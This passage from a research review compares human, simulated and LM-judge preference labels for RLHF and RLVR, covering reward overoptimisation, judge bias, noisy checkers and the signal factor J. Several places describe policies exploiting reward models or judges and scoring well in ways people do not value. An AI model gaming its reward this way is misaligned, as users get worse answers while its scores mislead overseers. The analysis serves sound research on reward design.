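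The amount of information in each set of labels fits this explanation. By the approximate 1/(1 − 2ρ)² rule, GPT-4's 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 6,900 perfectly consistent ones. The pool's labels, after a quarter have been flipped, carry about as much as 900, which is fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. The AlpacaFarm reward models were also larger than any that Gao and colleagues trained, and larger reward models overoptimised less. Developers who switch to a consistent judge can therefore expect to optimise for longer before the reward model fails, but not indefinitely.

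### Which methods came out ahead

The ranking of methods carried over from simulation to human feedback much better than the amount of optimisation did. Dubois and colleagues ranked the methods by win rate twice, once after training and evaluating them in simulation and once after doing both with human feedback. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which compares only their order, was 0.98.

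This correlation includes four models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B. Only the evaluator changed for these models. Their human win rates range from 7 to 70 per cent, so almost any reasonable evaluator would put them in the right order. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

Six models remain, and two of those learned from demonstrations alone:

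| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two columns differ only in the order of the two models trained on demonstrations, which used no preference labels. The evidence that rankings transfer between label sources therefore comes from four methods, which had the same order in both columns. Two random orderings of four methods would match one time in 24. In simulation, PPO led best-of-n by about one standard error, so even this order is not certain.

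The choice of methods may have helped too. Dubois and colleagues left two methods out of the human comparison because those methods had done badly during development, and reported no human result for DPO, which tied with PPO in simulation. They also chose the settings for the human runs from ranges that had worked in simulation.

The sizes of the gains matched less well between simulated and human feedback. PPO gained 10 to 11 points over the starting model with either kind of feedback, but expert iteration gained 5 points in simulation and 1 with human feedback. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers left the score unchanged in simulation and lowered it by 6 points with human feedback.

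The best KL penalty for PPO differed between human and simulated labels. Dubois and colleagues chose a weight of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, and they point to differences in the scale of the learned reward to explain the gap. Noisier labels shrink the rewards, but by the rough calculation above, the difference in noise between the two sources would justify less than a twofold change in the weight. The best weight also depends on when training stops.

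### The more faithful simulator trained worse policies

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether people would like policies trained only on simulated labels. Crowdworkers compared each policy's answers with those of text-davinci-003:

| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-n on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 43% |

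The noisy pool reproduced the effects of human labels on training, but PPO on its labels produced no improvement that people could see. The GPT-4 labels gave a misleading picture of overoptimisation but produced a policy that people preferred to the starting model. Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, and recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

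The trade-off makes sense if a simulator has to imitate the random errors in human labels. Researchers need those errors to study how a method copes with such labels, but would rather do without them when training a policy.

But the two conditions differed in their judges as well as their noise. The pool included ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, which the GPT-4 condition did not use. Dubois and colleagues estimated each source's bias by comparing the majority of four of its labels with the majority of four crowdworkers' labels. These majorities disagreed on 33 per cent of pairs for one of the best GPT-4 prompts and on 38 per cent for the unflipped pool. Part of this disagreement comes from noise in the human majority, but the pool's preferences may also be further from people's than GPT-4's are. People did not evaluate any PPO policy trained on the unflipped pool's labels or on GPT-4 labels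 with flips, so the 7-point difference does not isolate the effect of noise.

One result suggests that bias mattered. In the simulator's evaluation, PPO trained on the noisy labels beat the starting model by 10 points, but the gain disappeared when people judged the best such policy. Label flips cannot explain the disagreement, because the simulator evaluated without them. The policy had apparently learned to score well with the simulated annotators in ways that people did not value.

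The gap between human and GPT-4 labels is also hard to interpret. The policy trained on human labels had a win rate 5 points higher, even though those labels were much noisier. But the evaluators were crowdworkers too, so any tastes they shared with the annotators would have favoured that policy. With 805 test instructions, 5 points is about two standard errors of the difference, not counting variation between training runs.

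### Later experiments

Researchers have reused the AlpacaFarm labels. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, started from the same LLaMA 7B model and tested a loss called Pairwise Cringe. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down the rejected one for as long as the policy finds the two similarly probable. Binary Cringe instead treats each answer as simply good or bad. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators provided all the win rates:

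| Method | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| PPO | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 46.8% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 50.6% |

The best and worst methods are the same in both columns, which adds some support for the view that method rankings transfer between human and simulated labels. Human labels also did at least as well as simulated ones for every method, even though simulated annotators judged the outputs. For PPO and DPO, whose simulated results come from Dubois and colleagues, a likely reason is that a quarter of the simulated labels were flipped, so it helped little that they came from the evaluator's own family.

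In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a later and larger model, TÜLU 2 13B, with DPO on AlpacaFarm's human labels and on its GPT-4 labels. They then averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks by category. The average was 56.8 before DPO, 56.2 with human labels and 56.9 with GPT-4 labels. On instruction following, the scores were 44.2, 44.5 and 46.3. The GPT-4 dataset had about twice as many labels (19,465 against 9,686), so its small lead may be unrelated to the source of the labels. Benchmark scores are also a different measure from the human judgements that Dubois and colleagues collected.

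Two further experiments support parts of the account, though neither compares human and model labels directly. Dai and colleagues had people evaluate policies during PPO. Quality had improved by step 79 but fallen severely by step 158, although the learned reward rose throughout. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), PPO reached a win rate of 74.3 per cent with a reward model trained on clean labels and 48.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. The policy trained with flipped labels also moved further from its starting point, whereas smaller rewards alone would have kept it closer.

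None of these experiments repeats the comparison of human, noisy simulated and near-noiseless labels under human evaluation, so it is untested whether current judges would mislead researchers about overoptimisation as the GPT-4 prompt did.

### Human and perfect labels in control tasks

Researchers who train simulated robots and game players usually test their methods with labels computed from the true reward, so they face the same question. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that human labels gave worse results than these synthetic ones. People made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of labels. Adding random mistakes at that rate to the synthetic labels had little effect in most games, though it made results much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. As in AlpacaFarm, random mistakes at the human rate explain only part of the effect of using human labels.

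Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two sources more closely. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority verdict became the label. The synthetic labeller always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Each policy received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the last after 190,000 training steps, and then trained for another 310,000 steps. The table gives the average return as a share of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved:

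| Training phase | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 steps | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 steps | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After 190,000 steps | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After 190,000 steps | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two sources gave nearly the same results until the labelling stopped. After that, the policies trained on synthetic labels did better, with the largest gap on standing. A researcher who stopped the experiment at 190,000 steps would have concluded that synthetic labels were a good substitute.

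Random error is unlikely to be the main cause of the later gap, because a majority of 50 removes most of it except where people are almost evenly split. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the policy once the clips looked similar to the target behaviour. But annotators agreed more as training went on, with kappa rising from about 0.1 to 0.45, which would be surprising if the comparisons were becoming harder. A difference in standards would explain both the gap and the rising agreement. People may have agreed with one another on what good walking looks like but not with the formula that defined the true reward. The walker trained on human "walk" labels learned to run, with both feet leaving the ground. The same formula produced the synthetic labels and evaluated the policies, so any such difference put the human labels at a disadvantage.

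Human labels had an advantage early in training. After one round, when both sources had labelled the same clips, policies trained on human labels scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on the three tasks, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for those trained on synthetic labels. Yet the two sources had agreed on only 58 to 75 per cent of the labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to ties. The clips were mostly aimless movement, and people often called them equal. The synthetic labeller always chose one, however small the difference in reward, so even a perfectly accurate label can exaggerate a trivial difference.

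Discarding the pairs on which people disagreed did not reliably help. Training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave lower scores for standing and walking than training on a random selection, but a slightly higher score for running.

The choice of labels can also change how methods compare. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested three methods on control tasks with human labels and with perfect synthetic ones. Two performed about the same with both. The third, which combines a learned reward with the CQL algorithm, did much worse with the perfect labels than with the human ones. Tests with synthetic labels alone would have made it look like a poor choice for learning from people.

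## Policies trained on human labels compared with policies trained on model labels

To measure how the source of preferences affects a policy, researchers need to train two policies that differ only in their labels, using the same starting model, pairs of answers and training method. AlpacaFarm's comparison fell short of this because its crowdworkers both labelled the training data and judged the results. The best-known attempt is *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which first appeared in 2023. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with an LM judge in place of the human annotators.

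Lee and colleagues used public human preference data for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (92,000 pairs), giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones (over 40,000 pairs each). PaLM 2 L, the largest of their three judges, also labelled the same pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then optimised a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, against each reward model with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Three people then ranked the answers in each of about 2,000 sets across all tasks, without ties.

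The table gives win rates for the first two tasks, before and after a correction for the length of the answers:

| Comparison | Summaries | Length-corrected | Helpful answers | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Judge labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Judge labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

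The experiment detected no difference in performance between policies trained on human labels and those trained on model labels. If one comparison used 500 of the 2,000 sets, a measured win rate of 50 per cent would be compatible with a true rate between about 46 and 54 per cent.

The way checkpoints were selected may also have hidden a difference. For each policy, Lee and colleagues shortlisted four checkpoints with high rewards, then chose one by reading a dozen examples and using a language model to estimate how often each checkpoint beat the starting model, so even the policy trained on human labels received some model feedback. If the reward model trained on one source of labels led to earlier overoptimisation, as the one trained on human labels did in AlpacaFarm, this selection could have removed the damaged checkpoints before anyone compared the policies.

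### Why equal win rates do not show equal labels

Noisy, unbiased labels and consistent, biased ones can produce equally good policies. Suppose that true quality and the learned rewards are normally distributed, and that two reward models each have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality. The first was trained on human labels, and its correlation is below 1 only because those labels contain random errors. The second was trained on a judge model's labels, and its correlation is below 1 only because those labels are slightly biased. Best-of-16 sampling then raises true quality by 1.59 standard deviations with either reward model.

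With ten times as many labels, the variance of the first model's error should fall to about a tenth. Its correlation rises to 0.99 and its gain to 1.75, while the second model's gain stays at 1.59, so two models that tie at one dataset size may not tie at another.

A preference that human and model labels share, such as one for longer summaries, can also raise both policies' win rates. Summaries averaged 132 characters from the starting model, 161 from the policy trained on human labels and 164 from the one trained on judge labels. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The correction removed more than half of each policy's lead over 50 per cent. Part of what it removed presumably reflected better summaries, since a longer summary can cover more of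 the post. But if annotators, judge and evaluators all overvalue length, comparing the two policies can't reveal it, because both benefit. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the correction.

Two policies with equal averages can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the writer's age, while the one trained on judge labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Annotators who ranked 70 examples blind found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could have detected only a large difference.

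### Harmlessness

The two sources did differ on harmlessness. People rated 64 per cent of the starting model's answers as harmless, compared with 76 per cent after training on human labels and 88 per cent after training on judge labels. Length doesn't explain this 12-point gap, which was 13 points after correcting for length.

The human labels for this task may have been harder to learn from. A reward model trained on them matched 72 per cent of held-out human labels, compared with 79 per cent for summaries. A judge that applies one standard to every pair could produce labels that are easier to learn from, even if its standard differs slightly from the annotators'.

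But a harmless rate measures only harm. A policy that refused every request would score close to 100 per cent, so the judge's labels may have produced a more cautious policy rather than a better one. The task also used a different form of evaluation, in which each answer was rated separately instead of ranked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two answers conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60 per cent of comparisons, for both people and language models.

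### How closely the judge has to agree with people

A model judge can train a useful policy even if it agrees with people much less often than another judge does. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries instead of PaLM 2 L, agreement with confident human labels fell from 78 to 63 per cent. The policy trained on the smaller judge's labels beat the starting model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the policy trained on the larger judge's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The smaller judge's errors came largely from position bias. Because each label averages the judge's preferences over both orders of the summaries, this bias probably made many labels uninformative rather than misleading.

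A small improvement in the labels' agreement with people sometimes made a visible difference to the policy. Two prompts for PaLM 2 L produced labels that agreed with people 76.1 and 78.0 per cent of the time. People preferred the policy trained on the second set of labels to the one trained on the first 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after the length correction.

Differences of a few points between separate evaluations are weak evidence about the labels, and direct comparisons between policies are more reliable. Against the starting model, the two policies won 63 and 67 per cent of the time, both less than the 68 per cent for the policy trained on the much weaker judge's labels. The recipe that scored 67 per cent here also appears to have scored 71 per cent in the main experiment.

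Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the policy's reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, people preferred this policy's summaries 60 per cent of the time (56 per cent after the length correction) over those of a policy trained with a reward model on the same judge's labels. On helpful dialogue, the direct RLAIF policy beat the starting model 66 per cent of the time, even though the starting model was also the judge.

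They suggest two reasons: a reward model copies its judge imperfectly, and it becomes outdated as the policy's answers change. The way the judge is questioned may be a third. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of summary pairs when it scored the answers and on 73 per cent when it compared them. For harmlessness, the figures were 82 and 60 per cent. Position bias probably explains part of this gap. The comparison figures average the agreement over both orders, so a verdict that depends only on position counts as right in one order and wrong in the other. Averaging the preferences over both orders before measuring agreement, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, might reduce the gap.

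### Better labels or a better teacher

A policy trained on a judge's labels may improve mainly because its earlier training was poor. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) studied a common recipe in which developers first fine-tune a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then train it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. They used 10 per cent of their prompts for the first stage and the rest for the second, which used DPO.

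The preference labels raised win rates, often by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, with no preference labels, did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, the preference labels added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

A simulation with 100 possible answers suggests why. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a better policy than training on preferences between the student's answers, because the student rarely produced a good answer that could be labelled as preferred. The simulation put preference labels at a greater disadvantage than the main experiments did, since in those experiments one answer in every pair came from the teacher.

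The base model also affected the win rate far more than which model had written the answers in the labelled pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71 per cent when trained on pairs that included its own answers and 69 per cent on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45 per cent with its own answers and 48 per cent with Mistral 7B's.

In these experiments, the model that supplied the preference labels also judged the policies' answers to 805 instructions, using the same prompt, and no people judged them. This should have favoured the policies trained on those labels, so it is surprising that imitation did as well as they did. But a GPT-4 evaluator may favour GPT-4's style, which imitation copies directly.

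Sharma and colleagues did not test human labels, and they warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People can often recognise a better answer than they would take the trouble to write, so human preferences may add something that human demonstrations lack. For a language model, though, writing an answer can take less compute than comparing two.

Their result does affect how to interpret the gains in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Both policies started from the same model, so its quality can't explain a difference between them. But for summaries, that model had learned to imitate Reddit users, and people preferred each policy's summaries to the Reddit users' about 80 per cent of the time. A stronger starting model would probably have left less to gain from either set of labels.

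### A later comparison with GPT-4o

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained policies with DPO on human labels and on GPT-4o's labels, as baselines for a method that mixes the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each policy beat the starting model:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | not reported | 56.4% |

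For summaries, the near-tie between human and GPT-4o labels agrees with the earlier result from PaLM 2. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that model labels were as good as human ones for helpfulness and better for harmlessness on data from the same collection.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Xu and colleagues did not tune the judge's prompt closely to the data, while the earlier experiment used the best of several prompts for each task. They also trained without a separate reward model, and a language model evaluated the results. The win rates have no standard errors, which matters most for the one-point difference on summaries.

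The human labels may also have been unusually clean. The reward models in *RLTHF*, trained with human corrections on a small share of the pairs, eventually matched about 90 per cent of the held-out human labels on both datasets. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, reward models trained entirely on human labels matched only 72 to 79 per cent. With typical annotator error, even a perfect model would match only about 84 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure suggests that the human labels in *RLTHF* had been filtered or cleaned. If so, the comparison favours human labels more than it would with ordinary annotation.

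### When the evaluator shares the labeller's taste

If the model that labelled the training data also evaluates the policy, its bias can look like an improvement. Suppose the model always picks the longer answer, and training on its labels makes a policy replace answer A on the bread question with the longer answer B. Evaluation with the same model would then give the new policy a win rate of 100 per cent on that question, although 70 per cent of people prefer answer A.

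An evaluator from another developer, such as Claude when GPT-4o supplied the labels, avoids the most direct form of this problem but still can't detect biases that the two models share. The fairest test would use human evaluators who supplied none of the labels, and would separately measure known biases such as a preference for longer responses.

Human and model evaluators can also seem to disagree when the main difference is how often they declare ties. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four LM judges and a group of non-experts compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with its base model. The judges' majority vote favoured the trained policy 63 per cent of the time and the base model 13 per cent. The human majority vote favoured the trained policy 51 per cent of the time and the base model 9 per cent. With ties excluded, the trained policy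 won 83 per cent of the judges' votes and 85 per cent of the human votes. The check was small, but it shows why a lower human win rate doesn't by itself prove that the judges overrated a policy.

### Which tests of a reward model predict the policy

Training a policy and asking people to judge it is expensive, so developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of labelled pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether accuracy on such a set predicts how good the trained policy will be. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this by training nine policies that differed only in the reward model that labelled their data. They called the resulting benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

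Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one, with the same ranks used for all nine models. The nine policies trained on these pairs with DPO were then tested on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models.

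The policies' scores depended on the choice of reward model. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model on the site's Elo scale, or about 55 per cent wins in direct comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but within the margin of error. After a correction for length and formatting, the best policy still led by 32 points, so style in this sense explains only a small part of its lead.

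Frick and colleagues then checked which tests had predicted the scores:

- Accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.8 when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.
- Ranking 20 existing chatbots in the same order as people did had almost no predictive value. A reward model could do this by recognising the general style of strong chatbots, without being able to tell good answers from bad ones by the same model.
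- Accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer had some predictive value, especially in mathematics. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.6 for the average of five subjects and 0.75 for mathematics alone.
- Scores on RewardBench had a negative correlation with the results. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores can weaken or even reverse a correlation.

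With only nine policies, these correlations are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many measures will look better than it is. The accuracy test and the evaluation of the trained policies also used votes from the same website, so a reward model that had learned its visitors' tastes would do well on both. When the researchers corrected the final scores for style, the human-preference measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them just as well as before.

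The finding about accuracy conflicts with *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that reward models trained on human labels matched more held-out human labels than those trained on judge labels (79 against 74 per cent for summaries, and 76 against 68 per cent for helpfulness), but that the resulting policies were equally good. The held-out labels came from the same annotation project as the human training labels, so the reward models trained on human labels may have scored higher because they had learned those annotators' habits.

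This explanation doesn't cover the comparison between the judge's two prompts, where the reward model with 78 per cent accuracy led to a worse policy than the one with 74 per cent, although both were trained on the judge's labels. Accuracy may be useful for choosing among many reward models but unreliable for choosing between two, particularly if they make different kinds of error.

PPE doesn't settle whether human or model labels are better, because its nine reward models differed in size, design and training data, and none of the nine policies learned directly from an LM judge's verdicts. GPT-4o as a judge matched human votes about as often as the best of the nine reward models did (67.7 and 66.6 per cent, excluding ties).

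### Factual questions and other gaps

For factual and technical questions, most of the evidence is about labels, not the policies trained on them. PPE's correctness test used answers from four models to questions in five subjects. The best reward model picked the correct answer 69 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, no label source did better than 63 per cent. These models date from 2024, and current judges probably do better.

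A preference for length is more harmful here than in open-ended conversation. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which judging by its name rates answers by length, picked the correct answer 46 per cent of the time overall and 31 per cent of the time for programming. A policy that learned this preference would be rewarded for wrong code more often than right code.

Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer, but did not ask experts to label the pairs. Ordinary annotators and a strong model judge may each miss errors that the other catches. A direct test would be to train policies on expert labels and on judge labels for the same technical questions, then check the policies' answers against known solutions. The closest result so far is from Ivison and colleagues, who found that average benchmark scores hardly differed between policies trained on AlpacaFarm's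 human labels and on its GPT-4 labels, but the human labels came from crowdworkers and covered general instructions.

Creative writing has a similar gap. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a gold evaluator on Reddit votes on stories, uses it to label data for smaller Qwen3 judges, and then uses those judges to label the policy's answers, so the policy never learns directly from the votes. This design can show how well small judges imitate the gold evaluator, but comparing human and model labels would require training another policy directly on the votes.

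## LM judges that give the reward during reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments so far, a preference source labelled a fixed set of answers before the policy was trained. An LM judge can also score every answer the policy generates during reinforcement learning, as in the direct RLAIF runs of Lee and colleagues.

During reinforcement learning, the policy influences how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly favours answers with some property, and 1 per cent of answers have it. In a fixed dataset, that share does not change during training. In reinforcement learning, the judge rewards those answers, so the policy writes more of them, and the share can grow until nearly every answer has the property.

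Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the policy answers questions with known solutions and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker that assigns this reward may be a program that compares the final answer with a key, a set of tests for code, or an LM judge. Researchers can count a checker's mistakes on such questions, but not on tasks like writing poems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of these mistakes and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

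### The signal factor J

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Correct answers therefore earn an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, while wrong answers earn the false-positive rate. The difference between these two averages is

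J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the checker accepts 36 of the correct answers and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference between the two, is 0.7.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses an answer's average reward as the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm for RLVR, has the policy write several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. The false-positive rate is the same for every answer, so it cancels, leaving the true signal multiplied by J. If a checker reverses every reward with probability ρ, both error rates equal ρ and J is 1 − 2ρ, the same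 factor by which random flips weaken the labels in a fixed dataset.

GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this changes the share of wrong answers, p, during training. With a learning rate of η,

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of training. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers eventually replace correct ones. In this model, noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards while training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code. Accuracy on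 held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The learning speed depends on σ as well as J, and σ depends on which kind of error the checker makes. A J of 0.5 can mean that the checker accepts half of all wrong answers or that it rejects half of all correct ones. According to the formula, when 90 per cent of the policy's answers are wrong, learning is more than twice as fast with false negatives as with false positives. When only 10 per cent are wrong, it is faster with false positives.

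This may explain a result that Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments. When J was 0.3, the policy solved 16.0 per cent of problems if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent if most were false positives. Even with perfect rewards it solved only 20.8 per cent, so most of its answers were wrong throughout training.

### Accuracy is not J

Researchers often report a checker's errors as shares of all the answers it judged, which are easy to mistake for false-positive and false-negative rates. Cai and colleagues had an LM verifier and a rule-based checker judge one answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. The LM verifier wrongly accepted 168 answers (33.6 per cent) and wrongly rejected 81 (16.2 per cent). The rule-based checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 52 (10.4 per cent).

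Subtracting those percentages from 1 gives 0.50 for the LM and 0.90 for the rule-based checker. But these figures are the two checkers' accuracies, because each percentage is a share of all 500 answers. To calculate J, one has to know how many of the answers were correct. The table assumes 260, or 52 per cent, which is what the same model scored on MATH-500 before training:

| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy | J |
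|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM verifier | 70% | 31% | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The LM's J is at most 0.04 for any assumed number of correct answers, so its verdicts on these problems contained almost no information about correctness.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with each kind of reward. The table shows the average share of problems solved at the first attempt across six mathematics benchmarks:

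| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based rewards | LM judge rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |

For all four models, training on the judge's rewards led to a worse policy than training on rule-based rewards. But if the judge in these runs was the verifier with a J near zero, it is odd that three of the policies improved at all.

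A likely reason is that Qwen models can improve without an informative reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, versus 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The three models that improved under Cai and colleagues' judge are all built on Qwen, and the one that declined is a Llama model. Researchers still dispute why Qwen models improve with random rewards, but a Qwen model's gain is weak evidence that the judge can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

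### Random errors

If a checker reverses 40 per cent of rewards at random, J is 0.2, so the policy should still learn, but slowly. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025) tested this with PPO. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40 per cent of questions were reversed, and to 75.9 per cent when none were. When 50 per cent were reversed, which makes J zero, the model did not learn, as the theory predicts.

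But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on only 30 per cent of questions were reversed, even though J was 0.4. J measures the checker's errors, so it can't explain why one model tolerates them and another doesn't.

There are two reasons to trust the Llama result more than the Qwen one. First, Qwen2.5-7B's score of 4.8 per cent is so low that the model was presumably giving answers in a form the checker could not read. If so, part of its gain came from learning the format. Second, Qwen models may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. This concern applies widely, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

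The training setup also matters. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty but without clipping, which PPO and GRPO normally use to limit the size of each step. When they restored clipping in a short test, the policy trained on noisy rewards gained about 6 points.

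The KL penalty is one reason random errors can lower the final score as well as slow learning. Without GRPO's division by σ, a J of 0.2 shrinks the signal to a fifth of its size, which makes the penalty effectively five times as strong, and longer training doesn't undo that. Rad and colleagues predict that the policy eventually recovers fully, but their prediction is for training without such a penalty.

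The damage also depends on how the errors are spread over the answers. Plesner and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards for all the answers to up to 15 per cent of questions lowered scores by less than 2 points, whereas reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

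GRPO's normalisation probably explains part of this. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct. If the checker rejects all eight, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. If it rejects only one, GRPO gives that answer a score of −2.6 and each of the others 0.4, which pushes the policy hard away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel out over many questions, but they add noise to training.

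### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claim that this kind of training tolerates bad data. They studied errors in the answer key, which make a checker give the same wrong verdict every time. They argue that randomly reversed verdicts are a poor model of practice because most checkers are deterministic.

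Zhu and Kang first checked a dataset from Shao and colleagues whose answer key came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was supposed to be entirely wrong. Of the 20 answers they examined, 8 were correct, often because a problem had several valid solutions. With the help of GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

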